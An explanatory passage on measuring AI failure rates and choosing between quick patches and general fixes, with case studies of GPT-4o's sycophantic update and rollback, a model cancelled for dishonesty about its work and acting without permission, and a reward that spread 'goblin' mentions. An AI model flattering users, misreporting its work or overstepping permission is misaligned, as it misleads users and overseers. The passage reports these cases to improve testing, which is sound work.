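Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

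p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which was also used in the estimate for Waymo's citations. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%. The rule gives an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower.

When a situation is rare, establishing even a loose upper bound on its failure rate takes a lot of testing. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and, before a fix, passed it illegally in one encounter out of 100. After the fix, the fleet drives 500,000 miles without an illegal pass. That distance includes only 100 encounters, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, three times the old rate. If the fix had done nothing, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing no illegal passes. Showing that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass, or 15 million miles.

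Simulation can supply encounters faster, but they have to be independent. If engineers make 3,000 test scenes by slightly altering 30 recordings, and the software handles every version of a recording alike, they have tested only 30 independent situations and the bound is nearer 10%. The trials also have to resemble the cases the system will meet. An attacker chooses inputs that are likely to make the system fail, so a bound from ordinary traffic does not apply to attacks.

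Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A company that waits for complaints may record no failures because its users did not notice any. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Complaints about a chatbot have a similar weakness, because most users who see a bad answer may never report it.

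### Comparing failures before and after

As with Waymo's school-bus violations, failure counts before and after a fix mean little without the exposure, which is the number of opportunities to fail. Ignoring exposure can also make a bad fix look good. In a hypothetical case, a system fails 20 times in 10,000 encounters before a fix and ten times in 2,000 encounters afterwards. The number of failures has halved, but the failure rate has risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

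For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in hours of work or in tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses other software. They add that collections of incident reports without these figures can help find causes but cannot give failure rates. The opportunities for failure being compared also have to be equally difficult. Unequal difficulty was one problem with California's disengagement rates.

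If a fix did nothing and exposure was equal before and after it, each failure was equally likely to fall in either period. Three failures before and none after would then happen by chance one time in eight, which is weak evidence that the fix worked. Five before and none after would happen one time in 32. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence for the fix, because teams tend to act just after an unusually bad run, and such runs often end on their own.

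The definition of a failure must stay the same too. Police citations from before a fix cannot be compared with violations recorded by bus cameras after it. A chatbot's failure rate can also change because its developers switched to a stricter grading program. If they save the old answers, they can grade the old and new ones with the same program.

Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or policy and retesting whatever it might affect, because a result may not hold for the next version.

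### From stopping the harm to removing the patch

Developers can often stop a harmful failure within hours, but finding its cause can take months. In a sound repair, they therefore contain the harm before they fully understand the failure. They then look for the cause, test their fix on variants of the failure they did not use to make it, and check that the fix has not broken anything else. They also set a date to review or remove the containment measure.

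OpenAI handled the first of these steps quickly in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

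The prompt change patched the symptom. The rollback removed everything the update had introduced, so nobody had to know which part was at fault, but it also discarded the update's improvements. It could not remove any sycophancy already in the older version.

OpenAI's early view was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

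Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. Asking users which answer they prefer is a poor way to detect flattery, since people often prefer to be flattered. OpenAI then decided to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if other measures looked good.

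A local test like Canesse and colleagues' would suit this failure. The harmful variants could include a user who plans to stop taking a medicine and another who wants praise for a reckless investment. In the harmless neighbours, the user would have a good plan and deserve encouragement, so a patch that made the model criticise everyone would fail on those cases.

OpenAI caught a later regression before release and cancelled the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pressed ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it becomes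 difficult. Tests of laziness alone would have shown only the improvement. OpenAI treated bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release, though the case does not prove that the checks promised in 2025 led to this decision.

Finding the cause of a fault can take a long time, even when the fault is a silly one. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and it rose further in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that ChatGPT had offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely as any other to mention one.

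The investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward that OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with those words. As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI believes the habit spread partly because it used some of the model's own answers as training examples for later rounds.

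OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which is close to a general fix. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added a special-case patch for Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request.

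The longer list came from searching for other examples of the same kind of failure. The search also turned up many frogs, but most of those were legitimate, so a ban on frogs would mainly have blocked legitimate uses. OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the anti-goblin instructions, which makes it possible to compare its behavior with and without them. Developers could use the same comparison to decide when to remove the patch. If a model trained after the general fix does no worse without the instructions, they can be deleted. Unless developers set a date for that comparison, a temporary patch can easily become permanent, as Google's block on the label "gorilla" did.

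### When is a patch enough?

The goblin instruction was a reasonable patch even before the general fix, because the fault was easy to see and did little harm, and nobody was trying to provoke it. Other failures differ on one or more of these points.

| Question | A patch may be enough | A patch is probably not enough |
|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of failure are there? | Few, and new failures mostly repeat known ones | Very many, and most failures are new |
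| How bad can one failure be? | Minor or reversible, such as a spam message in an inbox | Grave and irreversible, such as a child hit by a car |
| How soon would anyone notice? | Within hours, because users complain | Late or never, because the user wanted the harmful answer |
| Does anyone search for a way round? | No, as in a private photo library | Yes, or further training rewards a similar failure |
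| What would a general fix cost? | More than the remaining harm | Less than the remaining harm |

The Good-Turing estimate uses a log of failures to predict how likely the next failure is to be new. But if a single failure could kill many people, a short list of known faults and quick detection are not enough. The system then needs a limit on what it can do, or it should stay out of service until there is a better fix.

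A rough calculation can settle the last question. Over T years, the expected cost of a fix is

cost to build + T × (yearly upkeep + failures per year × average harm per failure).

The numbers in this example are invented. A patch costs $5,000 to build and $10,000 a year to maintain, and leaves 20 failures a year. A general fix costs $200,000 to build and $2,000 a year to maintain, and leaves two failures a year.

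| Average harm per failure | Patch, over three years | General fix, over three years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $41,000 | $206,600 |
| $50,000 | $3,035,000 | $506,000 |

The costs are equal when the average harm is about $3,200 per failure. If the product will last ten years, that break-even point falls to about $640, because the general fix has more years to recover its cost. With a three-year horizon, it would fall to about $290 if the general fix held but attackers found enough variants to cause 200 failures a year despite the patch.

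The case for a patch is stronger when the cause is uncertain. Suppose the engineers have only an even chance of having identified the cause correctly, and a general fix aimed at the wrong cause would leave as many failures as the patch. The three-year break-even point then doubles to about $6,300. Spending a little more on diagnosis may therefore be better than starting an expensive repair immediately.

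The average harm per failure is the hardest number to estimate. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If one failure in 10,000 does $100 million of damage, it adds $10,000 to the average, enough to reverse the decision in the example. But the patched system would fail only 60 times in three years, with a 0.6% chance that any of those failures would be so damaging. A team that estimated the harm from its own records would almost certainly miss it. The team might also miss harm to other people, such as a user who acts on bad medical advice and never complains.

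The choice is often about timing, since a team can patch a failure now and build the general fix later. In the example, doing both adds $5,000 to the initial cost, plus the patch's upkeep until the general fix is ready. By the review date, the team will know how many failures got past the patch and how much it cost to maintain, and can redo the calculation with those figures instead of guesses.
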